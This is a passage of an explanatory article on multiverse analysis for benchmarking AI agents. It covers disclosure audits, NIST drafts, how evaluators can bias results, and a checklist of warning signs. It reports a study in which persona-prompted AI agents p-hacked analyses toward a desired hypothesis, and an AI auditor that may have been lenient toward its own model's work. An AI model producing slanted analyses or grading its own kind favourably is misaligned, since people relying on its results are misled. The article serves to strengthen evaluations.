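| Noise | Three repeats; each difference has a standard error of 2.6 pp from reruns alone, or 4.5 pp allowing for the choice of tasks |
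| Failed runs | 83 of 7,200 crashed (A 45, B 38). Each got one rerun, and the 9 that crashed again count as failures. Excluding them changes no difference by more than 1 pp |
| Cost | $9,031 for 7,283 runs, including reruns |
| Released | All transcripts, including those of crashed runs; results for each task; scaffold versions, settings and scoring code |

The claim comes first because a short phrase can leave out a lot. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on "a set of evals someone built". A report on a dangerous-capability threshold would replace the median with the best score and the result of retesting it on fresh tasks.

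### If the budget covers three specifications

With only three specifications, an evaluator comparing two models should usually spend them on three scaffolds and keep everything else the same. For the invented grid with the first prompt and the first set of tools, the report could be this short:

> Model A scored 42%, 48% and 44% in scaffolds 1, 2 and 3, and model B scored 36%, 43% and 45%. Each score is the average of three runs on the same 100 tasks. Each difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, counting only variation between reruns. Nobody tested other prompts or tools. Six of the 1,800 runs crashed twice and count as failures. The logs are public.

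This supports a statement about these three set-ups and shows that A can reach about 48% on these tasks. It also suggests that A's lead may depend on the scaffold. It can't show how much the prompt or the tools matter, and it is weak evidence about scaffolds in general.

Agreement between three specifications is weak evidence, too. If the two models are equally good and the differences have a correlation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, one or the other will lead in all three half the time.

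### What evaluators disclose now

Many published evaluations omit much more basic facts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the test dates. Among 524 that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

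The audit also measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time of the tests. It used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. (Starace cites the audit with a slightly different gap of 10.85 points.)

The size of this gap depends on an analysis choice. If a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and whose model had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also test newer models, or the assumed dates may be too late, so that the audit compares old tests with models that did not exist when the tests were run.

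How to classify "ChatGPT" without a version number matters less. The main analysis treats it as GPT-3.5, and a rule that takes the date into account lowers the median gap to 9.01 points. The typical paper is behind the frontier on all three estimates, but the largest estimate is three times the smallest.

Most of these papers are not about agents, but *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes a small audit of papers that are. One auditor scored each item of disclosure 0, 0.5 or 1 and cited the place in the paper or code repository that justified the score. Some repositories described a container (a packaged copy of the software environment) without giving the identifier for its exact version, and the auditor recorded that identifier as missing. This is a good standard to copy, though a second auditor would have shown how much the scores depend on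 judgement.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist based on details such as the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompting. A multiverse report needs these details for every specification.

The American standards agency NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to the draft for tests of agents.

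According to Princeton University's comment on NIST's draft, the draft says evaluators should consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals, and should qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It says the statistical analysis may not cover variation from the prompt format or the task environment. A multiverse measures that variation, so an evaluator could apparently follow most of this advice with a single set-up.

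The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement (they use five per task) and to ask how scores change with the prompt or environment. They also consider transcripts essential for judging safety. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, transcripts showed that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed.

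NIST has also published AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results. NIST's *New Report*, which announces it, warns that common analyses may confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The example report therefore gives two standard errors.

### How to game a multiverse

An evaluator can bias a multiverse without falsifying any results. If they drop scaffold 3 from the invented grid, A leads in all eight remaining specifications, by an average of 4.9 pp. If they instead add two slightly modified copies of scaffold 3 that score the same as the original, B leads in 12 of 20 specifications, and the median changes from +3.5 to −1 pp.

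The joint test can't detect either trick. With 400 tasks and the same pattern of results, dropping scaffold 3 would lower the p-value for the median from about .04 to about .01.

Stopping early can have the same effect, and it leaves no discarded results for anyone to find. An evaluator who tests the scaffolds in order and stops after the second can report eight wins for A, and nobody will know what would have happened with the third. Stopping early can also make equally capable models look different. Suppose an evaluator adds tasks in five equal batches, tests at the 5% level after each batch, and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%.

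Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) demonstrated this kind of manipulation in *One Model Many Scores*, which is about fairness rather than agents. In a case study on predicting public health insurance coverage, the same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how they evaluated it. Someone could make a discriminatory model look fair without changing the model. They suggest multiverse analysis as a defence because it shows the favourable score next to all the others. But the defence fails if the person manipulating the score also picks the specifications to suit the result.

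AI agents make it easy to produce many analyses to pick from. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models analyse three datasets: the football data used to test ForkSCOPE, a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and American election surveys. For each dataset, every agent tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity. Each agent got one of five prompts, or personas. The most sceptical prompt described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most biased openly encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result).

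Between those two personas, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the coding trial. The big shifts came from telling the agent to look for support, while calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. Results also varied with the underlying model, especially on the football data and the coding trial. Bertran and colleagues can attribute these differences to the personas and models because they assigned both themselves.

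An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the transcripts and rejected a third of the 4,946 analyses as invalid. It rejected 57% of the analyses from the most biased persona and 23% from the neutral one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it, so many of the biased analyses looked sound. The auditor also rejected 18% of the analyses by agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 26–48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may be more lenient towards work like its own.

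An evaluator could bias an agent benchmark's results by asking an AI for many scoring scripts and keeping only those that favour one model. Bertran and colleagues want researchers who use AI analysts to publish the exact prompts along with the code and data.

The same technique can help an auditor. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the football study and let them decide whatever it left open. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices hardly mattered. An auditor could have agents rewrite a benchmark's scoring code from its published description and run it on the stored logs. If the scores disagree, the description probably leaves out a choice that affects them.

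### What pre-registration and outside choice prevent

Pre-registration works against tricks that require seeing the results first. Once the plan is public, readers will notice if the evaluator drops scaffold 3, stops early or replaces the median with a more flattering statistic. But an evaluator can run the grid privately and then register only the favourable part. Public leaderboards make this easier, because they show which scaffolds suit a model. An evaluator can also pad the registered list with poor specifications.

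Researchers don't always follow their plans. Starace deviated from the published plan on tools and reasoning mode. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to classify papers with GPT-5.4-mini but switched to a DeepSeek model, partly because it was cheaper. Both papers disclose the changes, so readers can judge how much they matter.

If people with no stake in the result choose the specifications, the evaluator can't select the favourable ones. Outsiders can still choose badly out of habit or ignorance, and a developer who sees the list early can tune its model or scaffold to it. To prevent such tuning, the outsiders could publish a long list of acceptable specifications and draw some at random after the developer has fixed the model version. Someone would also have to check the logs, because the evaluator could still leave out crashed runs.

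### Warning signs and how to check them

An auditor can begin by checking that the number of runs in the logs equals the number of specifications times the numbers of models, tasks and repeats, apart from documented reruns. If runs are missing, the auditor can calculate how much they could change the score. Suppose the logs contain 240 of model A's 300 runs in one specification, and 120 of those 240 succeeded. The reported score is 50%, but the score for all 300 runs could be as low as 40% if every missing run failed, or as high as 60% if every one succeeded.

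Reruns also need a rule. Starace reran attempts that had crashed or never started, but not those that ended in a wrong answer. Rerunning wrong answers would give the agent extra chances and raise its score.

Some warning signs have innocent explanations. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others. That can be a sensible use of limited staff, but it makes comparisons between the models less reliable.

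| Warning sign | Check that reveals the problem |
|---|---|
| All specifications share one scaffold family | Compare the scaffolds' code and prompts for a common origin, then run both models in an unrelated scaffold |
| Several specifications are near-copies | Compare their settings and their results on each task, merge the near-copies and recalculate the median |
| The evaluator ran fewer specifications than the options allow | Multiply the numbers of options, compare the total with the registered plan and ask why each missing combination is missing |
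| Crashed runs vanish | Count the runs in the logs, score crashes as failures, then repeat the analysis on only the tasks that every specification completed |
| Some tasks got extra attempts | Search the logs for reruns that followed a wrong answer rather than a crash |
| The report gives only the share of significant results | Ask for every difference and the results for each task, then run the joint test by swapping the models' labels |
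| The evaluator tuned one model's scaffold but not the other's | Compare the change history and the number of trial runs for each model, then run both in a scaffold that nobody has adjusted for either |
| The report has no estimate of noise | Rerun one specification several times and compare the variation with the reported gap |
| One model's scores come from someone else's publication | Compare dates, model versions and settings, then run both models in at least one shared specification |
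| The judge model comes from the same developer as one of the agents | Have people or another model regrade a random sample of transcripts without knowing which agent produced them |
| A model stays below a danger threshold, but only in weak set-ups | Run it in the strongest public scaffold with a larger budget |
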